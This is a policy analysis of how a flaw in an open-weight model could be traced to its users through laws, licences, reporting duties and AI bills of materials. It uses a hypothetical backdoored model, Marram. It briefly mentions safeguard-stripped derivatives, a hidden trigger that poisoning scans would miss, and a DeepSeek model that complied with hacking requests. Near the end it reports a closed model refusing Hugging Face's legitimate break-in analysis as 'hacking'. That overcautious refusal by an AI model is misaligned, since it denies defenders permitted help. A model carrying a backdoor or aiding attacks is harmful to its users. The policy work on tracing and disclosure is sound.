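DoorDash's answer depends heavily on wording, because the company used the $5,000 line to define "non-trivial" use. In November, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.41 per million tokens for ordinary, non-agent use. At that price, $5,000 buys about 12 billion tokens, or 3.5 million requests of 3,500 tokens each. A clinic that wrote 200 letters a day, at one request per letter, would need 48 years to reach the line. The line is sensible for judging how far a large company depends on Chinese models, but using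 it to decide whom to warn about a flaw would miss most small users. The answer also counts model families, while Marram's developer would need to know the version.

A company can report only what it knows. On the day Composer 2 came out, a firm whose programmers used Cursor would have had no reason to list a Moonshot model, so it could have given the committees an honest answer that was wrong.

The report's first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track" because users can download the weights without any commercial relationship with the developer, then adapt and rename the model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The three cases are good evidence that this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with a Chinese developer and had paid none, so neither their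 spending nor a developer's customer list would have revealed the use. The committees needed seven months to examine three companies that had already attracted public attention.

The evidence for wide use is weaker. The committees chose three companies they knew used Chinese models and describe them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show what share of American companies does the same. The report also cites Chinese models' share of downloads, which doesn't show where anybody runs them. It is a policy document by two committee chairmen who want less Chinese AI in American systems, and its 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials. The companies' own figures are the most useful part for tracking models.

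### Whom the warning would reach

Suppose Marram's developer tries all of these sources in the week after discovering the flaw:

| User of Marram | What could reveal them | How the warning could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with an open Ollama server | A scan | Through the internet provider, if the address hasn't changed |
| A programmer who calls Marram through OpenRouter | The host's account records | By email from the host |
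| A start-up whose public code names Marram | A code search | Through the project's page |
| A university laboratory | A published paper | By email to the researchers |
| A ministry with an offline network | Perhaps a tender | Through the purchasing office |
| A bank that copied Marram to 3,000 computers | Its own answer to a question | Directly, once the bank has answered |
| The clinic with the letter tool | An answer from Quill's operator | From the operator to the tool's supplier, then to the clinic |

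The developer should contact the hosts first, because one request to each could reach thousands of accounts within a day. It should scan for servers soon afterward, since more than a third of those in SentinelLABS's data never appeared again. A scan also helps the developer decide which servers are urgent, because Ollama reports whether a model can use tools to run programs or get data from other systems. Over 48% of the servers in that data offered this. Marram's flaw is far more dangerous on those servers than on one where the model only writes text.

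The bank is likely to be missed because it downloaded Marram only once, runs it behind a firewall and has never mentioned it in public. The developer doesn't know the bank uses Marram, so a general notice in the press may be the only warning the bank gets.

The clinic's model is even harder to trace. Inspecting the letter tool would show that it sends text to Quill, but Quill's replies may not name a model, and the tool's supplier may know no more than the clinic does. If Quill's operator kept a record of where its model came from, the operator would only need to email the supplier, and the supplier would only need to email the clinic.

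## What laws and licences already require to be disclosed

If Quill's operator had recorded which model it started from, the warning about Marram could reach the clinic in two emails. As of December 2026, the EU and US laws written for AI probably don't require a small company like this to keep such a record or show it to customers. They put most duties on the original developers of large models, and few of those duties concern what happens to a model after release. China requires some services offered to the public there to name their model. Some licences formally require more than these laws, because they bind everyone who passes a model on.

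### What EU law requires of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists four main duties:

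1. Keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the first two cover distribution. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the information for companies to include the release date, the licence and the "methods of distribution", and the list for authorities in *AI Act Documents* has the same three items. Marram's developer could comply by writing that the weights are on Hugging Face, without counting the copies or finding out who has them. Annex XII doesn't mention base models.

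A voluntary code of practice fills some of the gaps. Developers who sign it fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which sets out who may see each answer. These are the fields that matter most for tracking:

| Field | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and versions of the general-purpose models it was made from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
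| Secure hash of the files, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution channels | Yes, with links and level of access | Yes, with links and level of access | Only the channels open to them |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

The first row is the most useful, because it would let the maker of a product trace its model back one step. It is odd that the last column omits the hash, since companies need it to check exactly which version they have. The law firm Kennedys says signatories also promise to update the form and keep old versions for ten years. An investigator could find out in 2034 what a developer declared in 2026, if the AI Office asks for it.

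Repositories hold the download logs, but they have none of these duties for models that other people upload. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the developer the provider in that case.

### The exemption for open models

Many open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties. Article 53 waives them for a model that has a free and open-source licence, provided the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. The guidelines justify the exemption on the grounds that models released this way are already highly transparent. That is true of the model itself, but a developer can publish all three items without saying which earlier model it started from or where else it has distributed the weights.

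The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The AI Office's template for the summary has a field for earlier general-purpose models that the provider modified, so a provider that starts from somebody else's model should name it publicly. Of the EU rules, this one helps most with tracing a model's lineage, but it applies only to providers, and most people who fine-tune a model are not providers.

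The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and report serious incidents, but the provider of an open-weight model may never hear of an incident unless the user reports it to them.

Some well-known licences don't qualify for the exemption either. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a further licence above a certain number of users. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a further licence. Meta therefore can't rely on the exemption for that model, although most people call Llama open.

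Two of the conditions affect tracking directly. Suppose Marram's developer wants an email address from everyone who downloads the model, so that it can send warnings. The guidelines treat requiring personal data like charging a price, which ends the exemption, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A mailing list for flaw warnings seems to fit that exception, but a list that the sales team also uses would not. The guidelines also say that a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and onward sharing on similar terms, or to set proportionate safety limits on dangerous uses. A clause requiring every user to report each deployment to the developer could therefore end Marram's exemption.

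### When the maker of a derivative becomes a provider

The Act doesn't say how much somebody has to change a model before becoming the provider of a new one. The guidelines say that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and offer computation as an indication:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

If training Marram took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A fine-tune that took 10²⁰ operations used a ten-thousandth of that, so its maker has no obligations as a model provider.

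Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 10²⁰ operations would train Marram's eight billion weights on about two billion tokens, or seven million clinic letters of 300 tokens each. Reaching the threshold would take about 21 trillion tokens. Quantisation and simple averaging involve no training, so they can't reach it.

The maker of a derivative may not know how much computation the original took. The documentation form withholds that figure from companies building on the model, and exempt developers don't have to fill in the form. If the maker can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a fixed line:

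| What the maker knows | Line |
|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ |
| Nothing, and the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Nothing, and the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For Marram, secrecy would lower the line thirtyfold, but the fine-tune would still be 330 times below it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. There is a good case for a high threshold, because Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes, many of them by individuals, and requiring a copyright policy for each would create a lot of paperwork while doing very little for safety.

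But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's safeguards can take minutes, and thousands of the derivatives on Hugging Face were made for that purpose. Their makers use far less computation than the Act's threshold, so its duties for general-purpose models don't require them to identify the base model or notify its developer.

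A maker who crosses the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new model does too, and its maker must notify the Commission.

A product's maker can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines make that company the model's provider, so the company becomes responsible for the paperwork instead of the developer.

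This summer's reform left the one-third rule in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amending regulation of 27 July 2026, lists 11 changes to the Act, and none affects the rule or the duties in Article 53. The reform did delay the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Because the rule is in guidelines, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

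### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to EUbusiness, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, so many older models that companies still run have no paperwork yet.

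The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but that doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people already have. More practically, the supplier of the clinic's letter tool has the right to complain to the AI Office if a model's provider breaks the rules, for instance by withholding information the supplier is entitled to.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers developers of frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times Marram's total. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California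 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). These large developers also report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025).

The main duty that continues after release is to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody uses a published model to cause a disaster, the developer may have to report it, but the law doesn't require the developer to look for copies or derivatives. The law's security provisions apply to "unreleased model weights", so they don't cover weights that anyone can already download.

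A separate California law applies to much smaller developers. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, anyone who makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians must post documentation about the training data. That could include a public fine-tune of Marram. But the documentation describes data, so a tracker might learn that the developer used clinic letters without learning that the model started from Marram.

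Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As bills, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 applied only to large developers of frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out. California later extended its transparency report requirement to smaller frontier developers. The RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires anyone to record where published weights go.

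### Federal review and export rules

The federal government has no general disclosure law for open-weight models, although the next section covers several proposals. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) takes the exemption to cover Chinese open models as well. Outsiders can't check whether it does without seeing the framework.

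MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove its risks. The usual reply is that users can strip out any safeguards the review required. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that Hugging Face and the big cloud companies could enforce a ban on models that fail the review. Those companies would need the provenance tests described earlier to recognise altered and renamed copies of a banned model. The review would add little to tracking, because it takes place before release.

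Export controls normally create a record of who receives what, because an exporter has to name the recipient when applying for a licence. They can also apply to models that never leave the developer's machines. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

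Published weights are different because US export rules have long excluded most software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published ones, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A developer who puts Marram online therefore doesn't have to file anything that names the recipients. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but they can't work through the developer, who no longer controls the weights after publishing them.

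### China's filing and labelling rules

China regulates AI services more closely than model weights. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have filed. In an April 2024 notice, it told makers of AI products already online to display the name and filing number of the model they use, prominently or on the product's information page.

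Of the rules covered here, this one comes closest to what the clinic needs. If the letter tool were a public service in China, a page somewhere should name its model. That model might be Quill's, however, and the notice doesn't require the page to list Marram as its ancestor. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a private company's internal system or a product sold only abroad.

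Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the service provider's name or code and an identifying number for the content. An investigator can use this label to identify the service, which may then have to disclose which model it ran.

None of this stops a Chinese company from publishing weights, and it is unclear whether the government will restrict such releases. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. It could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 and evidently didn't consider their risks unacceptable. Webster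 thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change its mind. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. Even if China banned future releases, a tracker would still have to follow the models already published.

### What licences require

A licence can reach people whom these laws miss, because anyone who copies a model needs its owner's permission. The simplest open-source licences set few conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to keep the copyright notice, and the Apache 2.0 licence also requires a note on changed files. Some developers have written stricter terms of their own:

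| Licence | What the maker of a derivative has to do | Does it cover a hosted service? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice in copies | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Include the licence, start the model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Pass on the terms and use restrictions, mark changed files | Yes |
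| Kimi K2.5 | Keep the copyright notice, and display "Kimi K2.5" in very large commercial products | Yes, if the product is large enough |

Whether a licence can help the clinic depends on the last column. Quill's operator never passes on a copy, so an Apache licence would not require it to mention Marram. Terms like Llama's would require it to display Marram's name.

Meta's naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so it is one of the few disclosure duties that apply to distillation. Even prominent developers do not always comply. DeepSeek's distilled model with eight billion weights started from Llama 3.1 and is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The name includes "Llama", which makes the connection clear, but the licence requires the name to begin with it.

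A private contract can replace the public licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a product to display the model's name once it has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. If the partnership behind Cursor's Composer 2 had its own attribution terms, this requirement may never have applied to Cursor, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

Other clauses restrict what people may do with a model, for example by banning harassment or military use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that only about 650,000 had a licence. It reports that 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. These must be shares of the licensed models, or about 79,000 and 400,000 models. Llama and Gemma had use restrictions, while the main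 model families from Mistral, IBM and Alibaba had ordinary open-source licences.

Most of these clauses don't require disclosure, but one forbids intentional deception, including failure to tell end users about a system's known dangers. McDuff and colleagues offered this clause as an option in their licence generator, and people included it in a quarter of the 308 licences they made there. If Marram's licence had a similar clause, it could oblige the letter tool's supplier to warn the clinic once the supplier knew about the flaw.

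Licences are also hard to enforce. Usually only the model's owner can act on a breach, and the owner first has to find it. McDuff and colleagues say tracking which licences people choose has become fairly easy, but call for new tools to track whether users obey them.

### How far the terms travel

A use restriction helps a tracker only if people using a model's descendants can still find it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often they can. They collected the records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between models. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

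A program searched each model's licence for prohibitions such as "must not" near words for harms such as surveillance or malware. Where only the name of a standard licence was given, the program used that licence's usual text. On 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, 96% of the restrictions the program reported were real, and it found 91% of the restrictions in the licences.

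The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps ≈ 2^(−h ÷ 1.31)

By this curve, about 59% of a restricted model's direct derivatives show a restriction, as do 35% of the next generation and 20% of the one after that. After seven steps, the share is about 2%.

A model with a missing restriction may still clearly declare a permissive licence, so Xu and colleagues also measured how many descendants had enough public evidence to judge their status. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognisable, or if it was a merge of parents with conflicting terms that nobody had resolved. Only 38% of direct derivatives could be judged. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The "governance horizon" in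 the paper's title is the depth at which this share drops below 20%, which is seven steps.

The problem is closer than the seven-generation horizon suggests. Very few recorded families are that deep, so for most of Marram's derivatives the relevant figure is the 38% after a single step.

The test is strict, however. It counts a derivative with no licence of its own as undecidable even if its page links to a base model with a clear licence, where a careful reader could find the terms. As Xu and colleagues stress, the study measures what people can find out from public records, and a legal obligation still applies when a derivative's page doesn't repeat it.

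Merging models weakens the licence terms a little further. Among merged models with a mix of restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents all had restrictions. The gap stayed at about two percentage points after the researchers matched similar models, but differences in the models' ages may explain part of it.

For comparison, the team traced GPL packages through PyPI, the main collection of Python software. The GPL requires derivative software to stay under the same terms. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the way people reuse models, because software packages list their dependencies in a form that programs can read. The comparison supports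 this only for later steps, because the loss at the first step is large in both cases. The two scales also measure different things.

They also simulated rules that a platform like Hugging Face could impose. Under one, a model without a clear licence inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. This rule didn't move the horizon when the platform enforced it on fewer than half of the unclear models. At 75% enforcement, the horizon ranged from seven steps to over 30, depending on which models the platform reached. Under another rule, every model has to declare terms, and the platform assigns restrictive ones if it can find none to inherit. This moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

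The second rule does better partly because it gives an answer where none exists. If the platform labels an abandoned model "restricted" because nobody knows its origin, the model counts as decidable, but the label may be wrong. For example, a researcher may have made the model from scratch and meant anyone to be able to use it.

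## Designing a duty to report: who discloses what, and when

A new reporting duty could get the warning about Marram to the clinic without anyone keeping a register of every copy. It could follow European food law, which requires a jam maker to be able to name its fruit supplier and the shops it delivered to, but not the people who ate the jam.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't name everyone who downloaded them, but each of those people can record where their model came from. If the developer then publishes a warning with the model's exact name and hash, anyone who kept a record can check it against the warning. Most of the duties below are meant to ensure that those records exist.

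### Five possible reporters

Five parties hold useful information. The costs here are rough guesses:

| Reporter | Tracking question it helps answer | When it should report | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who releases the model | Which models descend from it, and where it runs | At release, and within days of confirming a flaw | About a day per release |
| Repository | How far it has spread, and what descends from it | Monthly, with removals on the same day | A program, plus staff time for removals |
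| Modifier | What descends from it | At upload or first sale | Seconds with good software, up to an hour by hand |
| Hosting service | Where it runs, and how many customers use it | Every quarter, and within a day of a flaw warning | A few days to set up |
| Deployer | Who uses it, and for what | On request, from a list it keeps current | Weeks for a large company's first list, an hour or two for a clinic |

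The developer should supply reference data that lets others recognise the model: an exact name and version, a hash for every official file, test prompts with the model's usual answers, and a contact address for reporting flaws. Anyone can check the hashes and run the prompts on the public files. Some of the prompts should go to a national laboratory and stay secret, because a service trying to hide which model it runs could route published prompts to a different one.

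The developer is often abroad. The leading open-weight models that Hedlin lists, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all come from Chinese companies. A repository or laboratory can compute hashes and record test answers without the developer's help, but only the developer can explain how a model was trained or promise to answer messages about a flaw. China's rules may also change what its developers can share. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. The controls would cover deploying some models overseas but not access through an API, which leaves the weights on the developer's machines. It is unclear whether posting weights on a public website would count as deployment. Other countries should design a system that still works if Chinese developers stop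 cooperating.

A repository should publish each model's download count, the number of distinct addresses those downloads came from, and the base model its uploader declared. It should also keep a list of removed models with their hashes and the reason for each removal. Without that list, deleting a parent model leaves its derivatives with no traceable origin. Outsiders can compare the published figures with their own saved copies, and an auditor can check a sample against the server logs. The repository can forward a warning to an uploader's account without revealing or even knowing the owner's name, which makes anonymity less of a problem. A foreign repository may not publish these records, and trackers then have to collect whatever its public pages show.

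A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, would make American repositories responsible for much more. The Commerce Department would treat them as part of the supply chain for communications technology. It could use an existing executive order to demand provenance documents and automated scans for known signs of poisoning. The department would supervise a few companies instead of hundreds of thousands of uploaders, and Congress wouldn't need to pass a law. But the order is about threats from foreign adversaries, so a court might not let the department apply it to a whole repository. A scan for known signs would also have missed the trigger in Marram, since nobody knew about it.

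Modifiers should declare the base model's name, version and hash, along with the method they used to modify it. Weight tests can check the declaration if the derivative is public. If an anonymous modifier declares nothing, the repository can label the model "lineage undeclared" and leave it out of search results. This gives the uploader a reason to declare the base model without anyone having to identify them. Disclosure by modifiers is especially important when a regulator has no authority over the original developer. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face. An American or European regulator can't order Alibaba to list those derivatives, but it can ask companies in its own country which base models they used.

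Quill's operator never uploaded its fine-tune, so a duty to report only at upload would miss it, but a duty on hosting services would cover it. The operator would report the model it runs, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and the number of customer accounts in broad bands, such as 100 to 1,000. An auditor could compare the report with billing records or test the service with the secret prompts. The duty should cover only companies that choose the model or offer it by name. A company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know what its customers run on them, and finding out would mean searching their disks. A government can require foreign hosts to report if they sell to customers in its country, but enforcement will be difficult unless those customers also refuse suppliers who don't comply.

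Only the deployer knows what a model is used for and whether it can read email from strangers or move money. Deployers are usually easy to identify, even when their suppliers are abroad. An inspector can compare a deployer's list of models with its suppliers' lists and with recorded traffic. Deployers should normally keep these lists and show them when a regulator has a reason to ask, because a central file showing which hospitals run which models would be very useful to an attacker who had just learned of Marram's flaw.

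### An AI bill of materials, field by field

An AI bill of materials could give each buyer most of this information. It extends the software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components.

Suppose that an invented company, Saltmarsh Software, sells a ferry line a chatbot that answers passengers' questions. Saltmarsh built it on a fine-tuned Marram. Its list might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

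| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Saltmarsh Software, 3 December 2026 | Shows whether the list is older than the product |
| Product | FerryDesk 2.4 | Ties the list to one version |
| Function and access | Answers passengers, and can read and change bookings | Shows how much harm a flaw could do |
| Model as shipped | FerryDesk-Chat 3, 4-bit, SHA-256 5e1c…a07f | Lets the ferry line confirm which file it has |
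| Base model | Marram-8B 1.0, SHA-256 91b4…e2d8 | Connects the product to warnings about Marram |
| Changes to the base | LoRA adapter combined with the weights, then quantised | Shows what Saltmarsh must redo after a repair |
| Licence | Marram's licence, with notices attached | Shows the terms that came with the base |
| Training data | 40,000 past support chats, names removed | Helps with privacy questions and faults in the data |
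| Other models | Samphire-Embed, which finds relevant help pages; base unknown | Covers the small models that people forget |
| Software | vLLM 0.11 | Connects the product to ordinary software warnings |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers in Ireland | Shows who holds passengers' data |
| Security | Signature checked before loading; no filter on incoming text | Shows what might stop an attack |
| Test results | 91% of 500 sample questions answered correctly | Gives a standard for testing the repaired version |
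| Contact for flaws | Saltmarsh's security desk | Tells others where to send a warning |

When Marram's developer publishes its warning, Saltmarsh can search its lists for the base model's hash, 91b4…e2d8, and find FerryDesk in seconds. The altered model that Saltmarsh ships has a different hash, which would not have matched the one in the warning. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) designs a list for secure research on sensitive data, with one hash of the model file and another of the model's outputs. Those two hashes tie a published result to the exact model that produced it, but matching a flaw warning to an altered model also requires the base model's hash.

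The rules should allow the entry "base unknown", because without it Saltmarsh would have to guess or leave the small model out. With it, the ferry line knows what information is missing and can ask for a weight test. If FerryDesk used a hosted service such as Quill instead of its own model, the list should link to the service's own list. The buyer would then also see any refusal by Quill's operator.

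The file formats are fairly mature. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two formats widely used for software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) dates the first version of SPDX to 2011. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and the standards body Ecma approved version 1.6 of CycloneDX in 2024. However, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* points out that lists designed for ordinary software don't capture enough about where models and datasets come from.

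Agreement on what to put in the file is much newer. In June 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published an outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) drafted a minimum set of fields for AI between August 2025 and February 2026 and published it in May 2026. These fields supplement the minimum for ordinary software, which CISA and agencies from many other countries updated in July 2026 (*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, 2026). OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of AI fields: the bill of materials itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

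The G7 guidance is voluntary, but it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change with the technology (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The tools are also at an early stage. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI*, an outside project that puts the fields into machine-readable form, is at version 0.1.0. A government that wants to require these lists should therefore fix a few essential fields in law, including the base model and its hash, and leave the rest to a standard that is easier to update.

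### The House committees' proposals

The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere made 12 recommendations in their November report, including an AI bill of materials and a standard for documenting where models come from. Neither of these binds anyone until Congress or an agency acts. According to IANS, the bill of materials is meant to help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

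The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee base their case partly on the history of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. In their foreword, the chairmen of the two committees argue that AI models are even harder to trace. Taking an inventory early would cost much less than searching for the models later.

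The comparison is right about tracing, but models are often easier to replace than equipment because replacing them doesn't require work on masts. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for a single embedded model, and the company said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

A provenance standard also has to define where a model comes from, which is hard when the weights and training data have different origins. For DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama, a single "country of origin" field would leave out either the American weights or the Chinese training data. Separate fields for the base weights, the source of any distilled data and the company that did the final training would avoid this.

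The more serious difficulty is that a supplier who declared a Qwen base in its product would lose business. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Some suppliers would therefore avoid checking what their products are built on. The committees could fairly reply that nobody can enforce a ban without knowing which models are running. Disclosure and the ban might both work if suppliers who promptly reported a newly discovered base had time to replace it. DoorDash estimates that six months would be enough for even the hardest case.

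Voluntary lists might avoid the problem, but suppliers may not make them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to put lower upfront costs ahead of security. That seems plausible for suppliers, who pay to make a list while their customers get most of the benefit. Large buyers, including governments, could change this by refusing products without a list.

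### Disclosure that informs and disclosure that deters

The Trump administration has considered a much simpler rule. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Three people told Reuters the plan was a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

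The aim here is to deter. Disclosure that informs gives people facts they need for a decision, such as whether to install a repair. Disclosure that deters makes a practice embarrassing so that companies give it up. The two aims call for different rules:

| Design choice | To inform | To deter |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All models, wherever they come from | Models the government wants people to avoid |
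| Detail | Exact version, base and purpose | The name of the model or country |
| Audience | Customers, security staff and regulators | The general public |
| Sign of success | Warnings arrive and people fix the flaw | Fewer companies use the model |

A website notice would be inexpensive and could reveal uses that no outside method finds. Customers may also reasonably want to know whose model processes their messages. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the plan as a step towards managing the risks of Chinese models, and said some risks remain even if a company runs them on its own machines.

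But a notice that only named the models would reveal very little about any particular use. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs mostly on American models and that it uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American service providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, also uses Qwen and says it "substantially retrained" the model. Both would post the same line as a company that sent customers' data to a server in China. A company could also honestly post nothing because it didn't know what its suppliers used. And if the flaw were in an American model such as Marram, no notice would cover it.

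Deterring people from using a model can also push them towards worse tools. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in with an American closed model, which treated the request as hacking and refused. Hugging Face then did the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A security team that had to announce its use of such a model might hesitate to use it during an attack. This case shows that avoiding Chinese models can make defence harder, though not that they are generally better for it.

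The government could instead publish what it knows about the models and let companies decide. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such tests would be more useful to buyers if they covered open models from every country, including their fine-tunes, in the same way.

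### Monitoring after 2024

In 2024, NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered three policies for open weights: restricting them, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or promoting them. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out the arguments for each, and the agency recommended monitoring. Under that policy, the government would collect evidence from developers, platforms and independent auditors, run its own tests, and build up the staff to respond if a model turned out to be too dangerous.

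Monitoring lets the government learn which risks are real while keeping the benefits of open models. But NTIA noted that monitoring needs expertise across many parts of government, that reporting can heavily burden small companies, and that compulsory disclosure can expose trade secrets. It also warned that a badly run programme could spend a lot without reducing risk much. For tracking, this last problem is the most worrying, because a government could collect thousands of reports without being able to connect any of them to Marram.

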